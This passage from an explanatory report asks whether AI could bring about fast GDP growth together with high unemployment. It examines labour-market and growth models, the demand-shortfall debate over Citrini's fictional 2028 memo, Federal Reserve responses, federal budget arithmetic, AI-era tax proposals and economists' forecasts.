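Past that point, people compete directly with machines and their wage falls to A, the return on a unit of capital. In Korinek and Suh's numerical example, Φ starts at 61 percent and there are 4.6 units of capital per worker. If Φ suddenly rose to 82 percent and firms had no time to add capital, output would rise by 31 percent and wages would fall by 64 percent.

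New capital raises wages again, because the tasks that people still do become the scarce ones. The result is a race between automation and investment. Under Korinek and Suh's assumptions, its long-run outcome depends on what share of the remaining tasks AI takes over each year:

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | Output and wages grow by 2 percent a year |
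| 2.5 percent | Output and wages grow by 5 percent a year |
| 9 to 18 percent | Wages grow, but more slowly the faster automation goes |
| More than 18 percent | Wages collapse to A and stay there |

In the first two rows, some tasks always remain for people. Korinek and Suh also simulate AI that becomes able to do every task within 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, while growth eventually reaches 18 percent a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, a burst of automation is followed by much slower progress, and wages begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

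*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) also found, in a separate simulation, that wage gains can reverse past a certain level of automation when capital is slow to adjust.

Korinek and Suh assume that wages fall until employers want to hire everyone, so in all their scenarios weak demand for labour lowers pay and nobody is unemployed. Their model can easily produce 5 percent growth, but with rising wages and full employment. It can also produce a wage collapse, but long-run growth is then far above 5 percent.

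In reality, many people would refuse to work for a third of their old pay, and unemployment would rise if they kept looking for something better. The model fits the very badly paid underclass in Amodei's January essay better than it fits 10 percent unemployment.

### Why people stay unemployed

Acemoglu and Restrepo don't model how a fall in demand for labour divides between pay and jobs. For that, economists use models of job search. In the simplest version, the unemployment rate settles at:

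unemployment rate = s/(s + f)

In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, Wang and Wong (2025) set the yearly rate at which U.S. workers lose or leave jobs before AI (s) at 0.207 and the yearly rate at which unemployed people find jobs (f) at 3.94. These rates give 5 percent unemployment and an average search of three months. Unemployment would reach 10 percent if s slightly more than doubled or if the average search lengthened to 6.4 months.

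Job searches take longer when skills do not transfer. When technology changes what an occupation requires, people who lose a job may not have the skills for the next one. Wang and Wong cite the economists Braxton and Taska, who found that technological change explains over 45 percent of the drop in earnings after a job loss. The effect was strongest in occupations that use computers heavily.

Acemoglu and Restrepo add in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* that such a mismatch weakens the productivity gains from the technology. This makes 5 percent growth with 10 percent unemployment harder to reach, because the mismatch slows growth as well as raising unemployment.

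Wages can also keep displaced workers from finding new jobs. Some employers would hire them if they could offer to work for less than the cost of AI, but minimum wages, unemployment benefits and people's own expectations limit how low pay can go.

Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market in which wages cannot fall at all. It has 300 people and 25 firms, and AI systems apply for the same openings as people. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant and replace an employee with AI if the savings cover the cost of dismissal. With AI at 70 percent of a human wage, the rise in unemployment depended on how strongly demand for each firm's product responded to price:

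| Elasticity of demand | Rise in unemployment |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 points |
| 2 | 4.1 points |
| 4 | 0.7 points |
| 8 | 0.3 points |

When AI cost as much as a person, unemployment rose 9.2 points at an elasticity of 2. Firms dismissed nobody, but AI applicants took many of the openings. Cheaper AI raised unemployment less because it led firms to expand, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument about so-so technologies would suggest. A labor market like this would be hardest on people looking for their first job.

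The simulation shows how such a process could work, but Fofanah chose stylised parameters and does not present the figures as forecasts. More than a quarter of the simulated people are out of work even without AI, and the model does not measure national growth.

### The Richmond Fed model

Wang and Wong's paper, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond issued as working paper 26-01, combines job search with growth. In their model AI learns from the people who use it. It makes them more productive, but it also becomes better at replacing them. Two equations describe this:

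yearly growth of AI capability = μH − δ

yearly change in employment = f(1−H) − sH − ρμAH

H is the share of people with jobs and A is AI's capability. AI learns from each worker at rate μ and loses capability through errors at rate δ. The last term in the second equation is the number of people AI replaces, and ρ measures how exposed their jobs are.

In Wang and Wong's model, an employer occasionally gets the chance to replace a worker with AI. The two renegotiate the wage, and if no wage suits both, the worker loses the job. With their figures, renegotiation always fails because AI is so cheap. Unemployed people don't undercut AI because the model assumes that the value of being out of work rises with output per worker.

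Firms also create more vacancies as productivity rises, so people find jobs faster, but employment still falls. It stops falling when too few workers are left for AI to keep improving, which happens when H equals δ/μ.

| | Start | After five years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 95 percent | 83.5 percent | 73.2 percent |
| Unemployment | 5 percent | 16.5 percent | 26.8 percent |
| Output per worker compared with the start | 0 | +49 percent | +366 percent |

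Over the first five years, workers' total output grows by about 5.6 percent a year, even without counting what AI produces after replacing them. Unemployment rises past 10 percent, to 16.5 percent. The model therefore produces Amodei's combination of fast growth and high unemployment.

Its calibration is weak, however. Long-run employment depends only on δ and μ, and Wang and Wong set both using measures that have little to do with how AI learns at work. They take δ from Moore's law, which describes how quickly computer chips improve. They base μ on the learning rate in machine learning, a setting that controls how much a program changes at each step of training. That setting varies by a factor of a hundred in the literature they cite.

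They then multiply it by the share of workers who use AI, choosing 30 percent from survey estimates of 20 to 40 percent. With a share of 40 percent, their formula would give long-run unemployment of about 45 percent. With 20 percent, AI would lose capability faster than it gained it, and job losses would never build up.

Another problem is how often people would lose their jobs. The published values imply that AI would replace the average worker after a little over two years of employment at the start, and after about six months in the long run. Unemployment would then be high because people kept losing jobs, even though the average search took only about two months. This is very different from the situation of a displaced office worker who can't move into another occupation.

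Wang and Wong say that the model's growth agrees with a Goldman Sachs forecast, but the two figures measure different things. In the model, output per worker grows by 7.08 percent a year, so it nearly doubles in a decade. Wang and Wong's introduction says Goldman expects AI to add 7 percent to world output in total and 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. Those 1.5 points would raise productivity by about 16 percent over ten years.

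Wang and Wong conclude that governments should subsidise jobs at risk from AI. Each employed worker helps improve AI that other firms also use, but the employer does not count that benefit when deciding whom to hire. A subsidy would lead firms to create more jobs, and AI would learn faster from the extra workers. Firms would still replace people with AI, which is efficient in the long run under the model's assumptions. Wang and Wong estimate that the best subsidy would raise welfare by 27 percent at first and by 52 percent after two decades. The argument for a subsidy could hold in other models where AI learns from its users, but the size of the gain depends on the same doubtful figures.

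Under other assumptions, such as much greater bargaining power for employers, the model has a second possible outcome. Employers keep their workers but pay them a lower share of output, AI keeps improving without limit, and employment ends slightly higher than before, so the economy grows without the unemployment in Amodei's scenario.

### Growth limits from tasks that resist automation

People might also stay employed because of Amdahl's law, which Amodei mentioned when he appeared with Dimon. The tasks that AI can't do limit total output, as in the Anthropic Institute's model, and people are needed to do them.

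In Korinek and Suh's numerical example, even unlimited capital could raise output by only about 52 percent unless AI could do more tasks. This limit rises as automation advances, so it does not rule out several years of 5 percent growth.

The limit also makes it harder for fast growth and high unemployment to occur together. If an economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions and AI takes over some of them at no cost, output grows only if the displaced workers move into the remaining tasks. If they stay idle, those tasks have no more workers than before, so output does not rise.

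This example assumes a labour force of 100, in which the number of people working falls from 96 to 90 over five years. Output grows by 5 percent a year, including 2 points from ordinary productivity growth. AI would then have to take over about 19 percent of all work, close to the 20 percent in the variant of the Anthropic Institute's model that came nearest to Amodei's figures. About 18 people would lose their work, and 12 of them would have to be working in other jobs by the end of the five years. The other 6 would raise unemployment from 4 to 10 percent.

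Two-thirds of displaced workers would therefore have new jobs, but their searches would have to be long. If the losses were spread evenly over the five years, the average displaced worker would be out of work for about 21 months, seven times the three-month average before AI in Wang and Wong's figures. With three-month searches, the same losses would add only about 1 percentage point to the unemployment rate.

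This calculation is deliberately strict. If AI's output can partly make up for a shortage of human work, growth depends less on displaced workers, and fewer of them would have to find new jobs. If AI could do almost everything, displaced workers would not be needed to relieve a bottleneck, but growth would probably be well above 5 percent.

### Assumptions that produce both halves

| Assumptions | About 5 percent growth | About 10 percent unemployment |
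|---|---|---|
| AI is much cheaper than workers, and displaced people change jobs quickly | Yes | No |
| AI is barely cheaper than workers, and displaced people change jobs slowly | No | Yes |
| Steady automation with flexible wages (Korinek and Suh) | Yes | No |
| Near-complete automation with flexible wages (Korinek and Suh) | Growth is much higher | No, wages collapse |
| AI learns quickly from workers and replaces them often (Wang and Wong) | Yes | Yes, then higher |
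| AI takes over about a fifth of work in five years, and displaced people need about 21 months to find other jobs | Yes | Yes |

The last row is the more believable of the two that produce both 5 percent growth and 10 percent unemployment, because it does not require the average worker to lose a job every few months. For it to happen, AI would have to save firms a lot of money and spread through knowledge work within a few years. Wages would also have to stay high enough that employers did not hire the displaced workers sooner, and total spending would have to hold up while millions of people were between jobs.

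## Spending, interest rates and public budgets

An economy can keep growing by 5 percent a year only if someone buys the extra output, and workers do much of the buying. If unemployment rose to 10 percent, people who lost their jobs would spend less, and the businesses they used to buy from might cut production and lay off their own staff. This shortfall of demand, as economists call it, could soon stop growth, and Amodei's combination of high growth and high unemployment would not last.

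### Citrini's slump of 2028

The best-known version of this argument is CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional investment memo published on 22 February 2026 and dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, unemployment has just reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak. The writers call it a scenario, not a prediction.

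In the story, layoffs begin in early 2026 and at first benefit investors. Profits rise, and companies invest them in more AI. GDP in money terms grows at mid-to-high single-digit rates, and output per hour rises faster than at any time since the 1950s. But displaced office workers spend less, and many take worse jobs, which pushes down pay in those jobs too. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. By the second quarter of 2027 the economy is in recession. Software companies then default on their loans, markets crash in November, and by the following June lenders are worried about the country's $13 trillion of home mortgages.

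In the memo, growth is close to Amodei's 5 percent at first, but unemployment gets close to his 10 percent only later, after output has fallen. Even the early growth may be below 5 percent in real terms, because the memo's figure is not adjusted for inflation.

The slump is severe because it hits white-collar workers, who hold half of American jobs in the scenario and account for about 75 percent of discretionary (non-essential) spending, according to Fortune (2026). CitriniResearch estimates that a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. Even if 2 percent of these workers stopped all such spending, the total would fall by only 1.5 percent. The rest has to come from the best-paid losing their jobs first, or from people who still have jobs cutting back because they fear losing them.

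The memo also gives the example of a company that cut its yearly spending on staff from 100 million dollars to 70 million and raised its spending on AI from 5 million to 20 million. Its workers have lost 30 million in pay. Half of that has become income for AI suppliers, who have to pay for chips, buildings and electricity, and the other 15 million has become either profit or lower prices for customers. Whether a slump follows depends on how much of the 30 million is spent again. Machines spend nothing on discretionary goods, according to a joke in the memo, but their owners do. CitriniResearch calls output that never circulates through spending "Ghost GDP".

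### Why companies might not hold back

If layoffs shrink everyone's sales, companies might be expected to see the danger and stop. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, built a formal model to find out whether they would. It has N identical firms in one industry, and each chooses what share of its jobs to hand to AI. Replacing a worker saves the firm s, the wage minus the cost of AI. It also costs the industry some sales, because the worker used to buy its products:

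ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

Here w is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the share of lost pay that displaced workers recover through new jobs or benefits. The lost sales are spread over all N firms, so the firm that replaced the worker bears only ℓ/N. Each further job is harder to automate than the last, at a rate k. The share of jobs that each firm automates, and the share that would give all the firms together the highest profit, are:

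each firm's choice = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

best joint choice = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their pay. Each replacement then saves a firm 0.70 of a wage and costs the industry 0.35 of a wage in sales. With k set to 1, the formulas give these results:

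| Number of firms | Share of jobs automated | Rise in profit compared with no automation, as a share of the original wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 percent | 6.1 percent |
| 2 | 52.5 percent | 4.6 percent |
| 7 | 65 percent | 1.6 percent |
| Very many | 70 percent | 0 |

A monopolist bears the whole loss of sales from its layoffs, so it stops automating at 35 percent, the best joint choice. With very many firms, each automates twice as much, workers lose about half their income, and profits are the same as if no firm had automated. A firm can't avoid this by automating less, because its rivals' layoffs would still reduce its sales and it would give up its own cost savings. An agreement among the firms would also fail, because each would gain by breaking it.

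Better AI makes the problem worse in this model. If AI produces more than the workers it replaces, each firm expects to take customers from the others, but they all do the same and the gains cancel out. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated job would fully correct the firms' choices. With seven firms, the basic version of the tax would be 30 percent of a wage. A universal basic income would help people live, but neither it nor a tax on profits would change any firm's decision. Retraining would help to the extent that it got displaced workers back into well-paid jobs.

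The model can't show that the growth in Amodei's scenario would end, because in its basic version AI does exactly as much work as the people it replaces. Output therefore never changes, and weaker demand lowers prices rather than production. The model can still explain why firms would keep automating while their profits fell.

Its owners also spend none of their income in the industry, an extreme assumption that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax in an extension. With the figures above, and leaving out the cost of installing AI, sales would stop falling if owners spent half of their wage savings (0.35 divided by 0.70) on the industry's products. Firms might still automate more than they would jointly choose, but demand would not fall short. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the evidence to look for is falling profits during mass layoffs, since ordinary theory predicts that cheaper production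 raises profits. They accept that layoffs have not yet been large enough for this to show.

### What could replace the lost wages

Citrini's essay unsettled financial markets, and within days Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, published a reply. Its main argument is that measured output can't surge while total spending collapses. In national accounting, someone buys everything an economy produces, as consumption, investment, government purchases or net exports (exports minus imports).

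This rules out Ghost GDP as a lasting condition, but it doesn't rule out the recession. Companies that can't sell their products make fewer of them, and the accounts still balance at the lower output. Citadel Securities' better argument is that other spending would probably rise as wages fell.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units. Ignoring taxes, workers receive 60 and spend 54 of them. The other 46 units go to business investment, government purchases, net exports and consumption by owners of capital. If output grows by 5 percent and workers' total pay stays at 60, workers still buy 54 units, so the other buyers have to take 51 instead of 46.

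| Workers' total pay | Required rise in other spending, first year | Required yearly rise over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 5 percent a year, like output | 5.0 percent | 5.0 percent |
| Stalls | 10.9 percent | 9.9 percent |
| Falls 6.25 percent over five years, in line with employment | 12.4 percent | 10.9 percent |

Extra output generates enough income to buy it. If output rises from 100 to 105 while total pay stays flat, the owners of capital receive all 5 units of the extra income. If they consume only 2, someone has to invest the other 3 or borrow and spend them. Otherwise, output will not reach 105.

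Investment is the most obvious candidate to fill the gap. Citadel Securities put spending on AI equipment and data centres at 650 billion dollars, about 2 percent of GDP. If AI investment had to fill the gap alone while all other non-worker spending grew by 5 percent, it would have to rise from 2 units to 4.8 in the first year. It would have to rise further if some of the money went on imported chips, which add nothing to domestic output. A boom of that size is conceivable for a year or two but harder to sustain for five, because spending by everyone except workers would have to rise from 46 to 58 percent of output, and companies build capacity only if they expect someone to buy what it produces.

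Lower prices would help too. If money wages stall but prices fall by 5 percent, people who still have jobs can buy about 5 percent more, and the first row of the table applies. Someone with no wage gains much less. Falling prices don't reduce debts, so a household whose pay has been cut would still owe the same on its mortgage. Citrini's story depends on households in this position.

Foreign buyers kept Ireland growing in the 1980s, but they are less likely to do the same for the United States. Exports are only about 11 percent of American GDP and would have to grow by roughly 30 percent in a year to fill the gap in the second row. Other countries would also be adopting AI, and countries can't all export more than they import.

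Government transfers such as unemployment benefits let displaced workers keep spending. The government can fund them by taxing the owners' extra income or by borrowing it. Citadel Securities expects democracies to do something like this if mass job loss threatens. It also thinks computing costs would limit job losses. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than companies now use, which would push up its price, and firms would keep workers wherever AI cost more than they did. This would protect demand but also make 10 percent unemployment less likely.

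Nineteenth-century Britain went through a long period of growth with stalled wages, known as the Engels' pause. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky had raised it with the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong, who thought a more careful version of Citrini's story could be defended. The comparison supports only part of that story. Real wages stagnated for decades, but output per worker kept rising. Britain's economy also grew far more slowly than 5 percent a year, so its owners of capital had much less extra output to absorb.

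Weak demand therefore threatens Amodei's combination of fast growth and high unemployment but does not rule it out. Investment alone could sustain 5 percent growth for a while. Sustaining it for five years with workers' pay stalled would probably also require large transfers or steep falls in prices.

### What the central bank could do

When demand is too low, central banks usually cut interest rates. Borrowing becomes cheaper, so households and companies spend more and employers hire. This works if the unemployed can do the jobs that the new spending creates. If the unemployed are former analysts and the vacancies are for nurses and electricians, extra spending mostly raises pay and prices in fields that are already short of staff.

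How far the Federal Reserve would cut interest rates depends on whether AI has raised the natural rate of unemployment. The Taylor rule, a common guide for setting interest rates, lowers the rate by half a point for each 1 percent by which output falls short of capacity. If the natural rate is still 4 percent and actual unemployment is 10 percent, Okun's law implies that output is about 12 percent below capacity, and the Taylor rule then implies a cut of 6 points. The Fed's main rate was below 4 percent in early 2026, so the Fed would reach zero before completing the cut and turn to other measures, such as buying bonds. If AI had raised the natural rate to 10 percent, the rule would imply no cut.

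In February 2026, Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve described something close to Amodei's scenario, in which growth stays strong while unemployment rises (Cook 2026, *Opening Remarks for the "AI and Productivity across the Economy" Panel*). In such a boom, she said, higher unemployment "may not indicate increased slack" (spare capacity). Cutting interest rates might then not reduce unemployment without adding to inflation, and the Fed would have to choose between lower unemployment and lower inflation. Cook thought education and workforce policy might be better suited to the problem. She presented this scenario as a risk and said overall unemployment was still low and layoffs subdued.

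Michael Barr, another governor, had told business economists in New York a week earlier that he thought the labour market was stabilising after slowing through the previous summer (Barr, 2026, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*). One of the three futures he then described has a giant population of "unemployable" workers, according to Gioino (2026), in *Fed governor lays out 3 AI scenarios*. Barr also warned that the Fed would find it hard to tell at the time whether AI's disruption was structural, like a mismatch of skills, or cyclical, like a shortage of demand. A third governor, Christopher Waller, thought Citrini had exaggerated AI's effect on jobs, as Longport's *Federal Reserve Governor warns* mentions in passing.

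Vacancies and inflation can help distinguish a shortage of demand from a mismatch of skills. When demand is short, employers have few openings and inflation falls. When skills don't match, many jobs stay unfilled despite high unemployment, and wages rise quickly in occupations short of workers. Citrini's scenario looks like a shortage of demand. Job openings fall below 5.5 million in October 2026, there are about 1.7 unemployed people for each opening, and the interest rate on ten-year government bonds drops from 4.3 to 3.2 percent. A central bank would have good reason to cut interest rates in those conditions.

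An economy can grow fast and still have slack if its capacity grows faster than its output. In the earlier Okun example, capacity grows by 7.4 percent a year and output by only 5 percent. That economy would have plenty of slack, so lower interest rates could raise growth and reduce unemployment. Fast growth with high unemployment would not last unless the Fed ran out of room to cut rates or misread the situation. If unemployment stayed at 10 percent through years of competent policy, the cause would more likely be skills or wages that did not fit the available jobs.

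AI could also change the interest rate the Fed should aim for. Cook discussed the neutral rate, which is consistent with maximum employment and does not push inflation up. Heavy spending on data centres and chips may have raised it for now, since companies are borrowing to build before the productivity gains arrive. It could fall later if more income goes to well-off people, who save more of it, because there would be more savings to lend. If workers were displaced during the building boom, the Fed would have less room to help them than it would a few years later.

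### Whether growth would balance the budget

According to the transcript that Chiang published, Amodei said at Davos that there would be so much growth that "the budget may balance without us doing anything". In the 2025 fiscal year the US government spent about 7.0 trillion dollars and collected about 5.2 trillion, leaving a deficit of about 1.8 trillion for growth to close.

Most of that revenue depends on people having jobs. The individual income tax brings in about half of it and payroll taxes about a third, while the tax on company profits brings in less than a tenth. Wages make up roughly two-thirds of the income reported on tax returns. If wages also account for two-thirds of the income tax, about two-thirds of all federal revenue comes from wages. That is about 3.5 trillion dollars, or 19 percent of total pay in a 30 trillion dollar economy where workers receive 60 percent of income.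 The remaining 1.7 trillion equals about 14 percent of capital income, although some of it comes from tariffs and other taxes.

Unemployment would also add to spending. In 2010, when the rate averaged nearly 10 percent and Congress had extended benefits to a maximum of 99 weeks, unemployment benefits cost about 160 billion dollars, a little over 1 percent of GDP. The same share of today's economy would be about 320 billion. The next table includes 300 billion for all extra support, which is probably low, since people without jobs also qualify for more help with food and health care.

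The table shows the budget after five years, in trillions of dollars at constant prices. Other spending grows by 2.2 percent a year in every row.

| Assumptions | Revenue | Spending | Balance | Balance as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 percent growth, pay keeps up | 5.8 | 7.8 | −2.0 | −6.0 percent |
| 5 percent growth, pay keeps up | 6.6 | 7.8 | −1.2 | −3.1 percent |
| 5 percent growth, total pay stalls, 10 percent unemployment | 6.4 | 8.1 | −1.7 | −4.5 percent |
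| The same, but revenue from sources other than wages only keeps pace with GDP | 5.7 | 8.1 | −2.4 | −6.4 percent |
| 10 percent growth, pay keeps up | 8.4 | 7.8 | +0.6 | +1.2 percent |
| 10 percent growth, total pay stalls, 10 percent unemployment | 7.8 | 8.1 | −0.3 | −0.6 percent |

Amodei's remark is reasonable for his higher growth figure of 10 percent. At that rate, the budget would balance in about four years if pay kept pace with growth. Even if pay stalled and unemployment was high, it would come close to balancing within five years. At 5 percent growth, balancing the budget would take about eleven years even if unemployment did not rise. With 5 percent growth and 10 percent unemployment, the combination people usually quote, the deficit might shrink as a share of GDP but would still be large.

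The fourth row matters because governments collect tax less reliably on profits than on wages. Employers withhold tax each time they pay wages, but shareholders owe nothing on a rise in share price until they sell, and a company that spends its profits on data centres can deduct much of the cost. Tax revenue from an AI boom could therefore arrive years after the unemployment.

The assumption that spending grows 2.2 percent a year is also optimistic, because an ageing population raises the cost of pensions and health care faster than that. The federal debt is roughly equal to a year's GDP, so if the investment boom raised the average interest rate on it by 1 percentage point, the government would also eventually pay about 300 billion dollars more each year, as much as the table includes for the unemployed.

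ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) argues that the tax base would erode only if the labour share fell dramatically and for many years, which the think tank considers highly unlikely because displaced workers would find other jobs. That condition is too strict, since five years of stalled pay are enough to lower the labour share from 60 to 47 percent in the third row of the table. But the same figures give some support to ITIF's view that the worry about tax revenue is exaggerated. By then, the shift from pay to profits costs the government only about 0.3 trillion dollars a year, provided that it manages to tax the profits at the present average rate.

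### Taxes when less income comes from work

Anton Korinek, the lead author of the Anthropic Institute's model, has examined the longer-run problem with Lee Lockwood of the University of Virginia. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, start with an economy in which output depends on capital and labour:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, A is productivity, K is capital and L is labour. The labour share is 1 − α, so a tax on pay at rate τ raises τ × (1 − α) of output. At the 19 percent rate estimated above, the government collects 11.7 percent of GDP from wages when the labour share is 60 percent, and 9.1 percent when it is 47 percent. As the labour share approaches zero, the most that any tax on pay can raise as a share of GDP also approaches zero.

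Korinek and Lockwood expect the main tax to change in two stages:

| Stage | Main tax | Supporting taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Current economy | Pay | Consumption, capital income |
| Work matters little, but people still do most of the consuming | Consumption | Capital income |
| AI systems produce most of the value and absorb a growing share of it | Capital | None |

A tax on consumption reaches people however they got their money. If the rate stays constant, it is equivalent to a tax on pay and existing wealth, and unlike a yearly tax on capital income, it doesn't discourage new saving. By itself, it would also fall on the unemployed. Korinek and Lockwood pair it with an equal payment to everyone, which makes the system progressive because poor people receive more than they pay in tax.

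The second and third stages lie well beyond Amodei's scenario. They require machines that can do essentially all valuable work, whereas at 10 percent unemployment 90 percent of the labour force would still have jobs, and taxes on pay would still raise a lot of money. Korinek and Lockwood's advice on preparing for these stages is still useful in his scenario. They suggest that governments improve their consumption taxes now and buy stakes in AI through public investment funds, so that the public receives some of the profits without a new tax. Raising consumption taxes during a shortage of demand would make the shortage worse unless the government paid the money out again.

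In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing AI services that people buy for themselves but not, for now, AI that businesses use in production, because a tax on robots or computing power discourages investment. They disagree in part with Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, whose tax is meant to discourage some automation, but Korinek and Lockwood consider only how to raise revenue, not how to use taxes to steer what companies do. A government facing 5 percent growth with 10 percent unemployment would have to weigh both aims, since a tax that saved jobs could also slow the growth that was meant to pay for support.

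### Anthropic's thresholds for support

In June 2026 Amodei's company published a policy framework that ties public support to the unemployment rate. Anthropic (2026) describes three levels of disruption:

| Unemployment | Main forms of support |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts for all Americans, insurance against a drop in pay, training grants |
| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment benefits, and monthly payments to people who have used them up |
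| Above historical peaks | Lasting income replacement and new taxes, with basic income and public wealth funds among the ideas to study |

Amodei's 10 percent unemployment falls in the framework's middle level, labeled "recession-level", where the proposed response is mostly temporary help. At that level Anthropic would also support government rules on how fast companies displace workers, if the rules applied to every company. But the framework mentions record output alongside high unemployment only at the highest level, where unemployment would be higher than the country has ever sustained. It gives no figure for the historical peak, which could be the 14.8 percent of April 2020 or the 25 percent of 1933. Unemployment could stay between 10 percent and either figure for a long time.

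Temporary support suits unemployment caused by a shortage of demand, which lower interest rates and public spending can end, better than unemployment caused by a mismatch of skills. Spain needed twenty years to bring its unemployment below 10 percent, and benefits that last one or two years would have run out long before then. Anthropic distinguishes a passing shock from a lasting fall in the demand for workers, but policymakers cannot tell them apart by the unemployment rate alone.

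The unemployment rate could also stay below the threshold if many displaced workers stopped looking for work. Anthropic recommends that governments also watch participation, wages and the labour share, but sets no thresholds for them.

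## Forecasts and surveys of growth and job loss

The models show what Amodei's combination would require but not how likely it is, so researchers have asked economists, AI developers and the public for forecasts. In the most detailed study, the median economist expects growth of 2.5 percent a year and unemployment of 5 percent in 2030. If AI advances very fast, those forecasts rise to 3.3 and 6 percent, well below Amodei's 5 and 10 percent.

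### The 2026 forecasting study

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the American public and 38 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The survey took eight hours on average, and the economists and AI specialists earned $100 an hour.

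Everyone gave a forecast that took all possibilities into account, and then separate forecasts for three levels of AI ability in 2030:

- Slow: AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
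- Rapid: AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can work in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person, but respondents could assume that companies would be slow to use it. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

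The table shows each group's median forecast for average yearly growth from 2025 to 2029. The brackets give the median low forecast, which respondents thought growth had a 10 percent chance of falling below, and the median high forecast, which they thought it had a 10 percent chance of exceeding.

| Group | Growth, all possibilities | Growth, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent (1.0 to 4.0) | 3.3 percent (1.2 to 5.5) |
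| AI company staff and policy researchers | 2.5 percent (1.2 to 4.4) | 3.7 percent (2.2 to 6.5) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent (1.0 to 4.0) | 3.7 percent (2.0 to 6.0) |
| General public | 2.4 percent (1.0 to 3.9) | 3.5 percent (2.0 to 6.0) |

Growth of 5 percent is above every group's high forecast when forecasters consider all possibilities, but within every group's range in the rapid scenario. The forecasts are five-year averages, so the table understates the chance of 5 percent growth in a single year.

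The economists' other median forecasts for 2030 show where they expect the effects on work to appear:

| | Start of 2025 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent | 6 percent |
| Participation rate | 62.6 percent | 61.5 percent | 60.7 percent | 59.3 percent |
| Yearly growth in labour productivity | 1.9 percent | 2.0 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.2 percent |

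Even in the rapid scenario, productivity grows at only half the 6.4 percent a year that Amodei's milder combination, 5 percent GDP growth with 10 percent unemployment, would require over five years. Unemployment among people aged 20 to 24, the group most exposed to the loss of entry-level jobs, reaches 11 percent in the rapid scenario and 9 percent in the slow one.

The job losses are larger than the unemployment forecasts suggest, because most of the additional people without jobs would have left the labour force and would not count as unemployed. At the start of 2025, about 60 of every 100 American adults had a job. If 59.3 percent of adults were in the labour force and 6 percent of those were unemployed, fewer than 56 would have one. That is a fall of about 7 percent, slightly more than the 6.25 percent in the worked example of Amodei's scenario. An ageing population accounts for part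 of the fall. If participation stayed at its slow-scenario level of 61.5 percent and the extra people kept looking for work, unemployment would be about 9.4 percent.

This calculation combines answers to separate questions, and the medians are not quite consistent. If employment per adult falls by 7 percent over five years while productivity grows by 3.2 percent a year, output per adult grows by about 1.7 percent a year. To reach the 3.3 percent annual growth that the economists expect, the adult population would have to grow by about 1.6 percent a year, which is unusually fast for the United States. The median answer to each question can come from a different person, so the study may not include anyone who expects all of these outcomes.

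Most economists attributed their modest growth forecasts to the time it takes to put a new technology to use. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also cited trade wars, lower immigration and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought that rapid AI progress could itself slow growth if many people left work or social unrest followed.

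### The chance of both together

Karger and colleagues asked about growth and unemployment separately. They did not ask how likely both were to be high in the same year, and the separate answers are not enough to work that out.

Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario. A quarter of the pooled distribution lay above 4.7 percent growth and a tenth above 6.4 percent, so the pooled chance of at least 5 percent growth is a little over one in five. For unemployment they published only the median and the standard deviation (3 points), which suggest roughly a one in ten chance of reaching 10 percent.

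| How growth and unemployment are related in the rapid scenario | Chance of at least 5 percent growth with at least 10 percent unemployment |
|---|---|
| High unemployment occurs only when growth is weak | 0 |
| The two are unrelated | About 2 percent |
| High unemployment occurs only when growth is fast | About 10 percent |

Okun's law supports the first row, and Amodei's argument supports the last. The economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14 percent chance. Across all three scenarios, the same method gives about a 5 percent chance of 10 percent unemployment by 2030 for any reason, including an ordinary recession. The chance of Amodei's combination therefore cannot be higher than that.

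### What the forecasters disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variation in the pooled forecasts into parts. For the economists' forecasts of unemployment in 2030, about 84 percent of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about what unemployment would be at a given level of AI contributed 15 percent, and disagreement about which level AI would reach contributed 0.2 percent.

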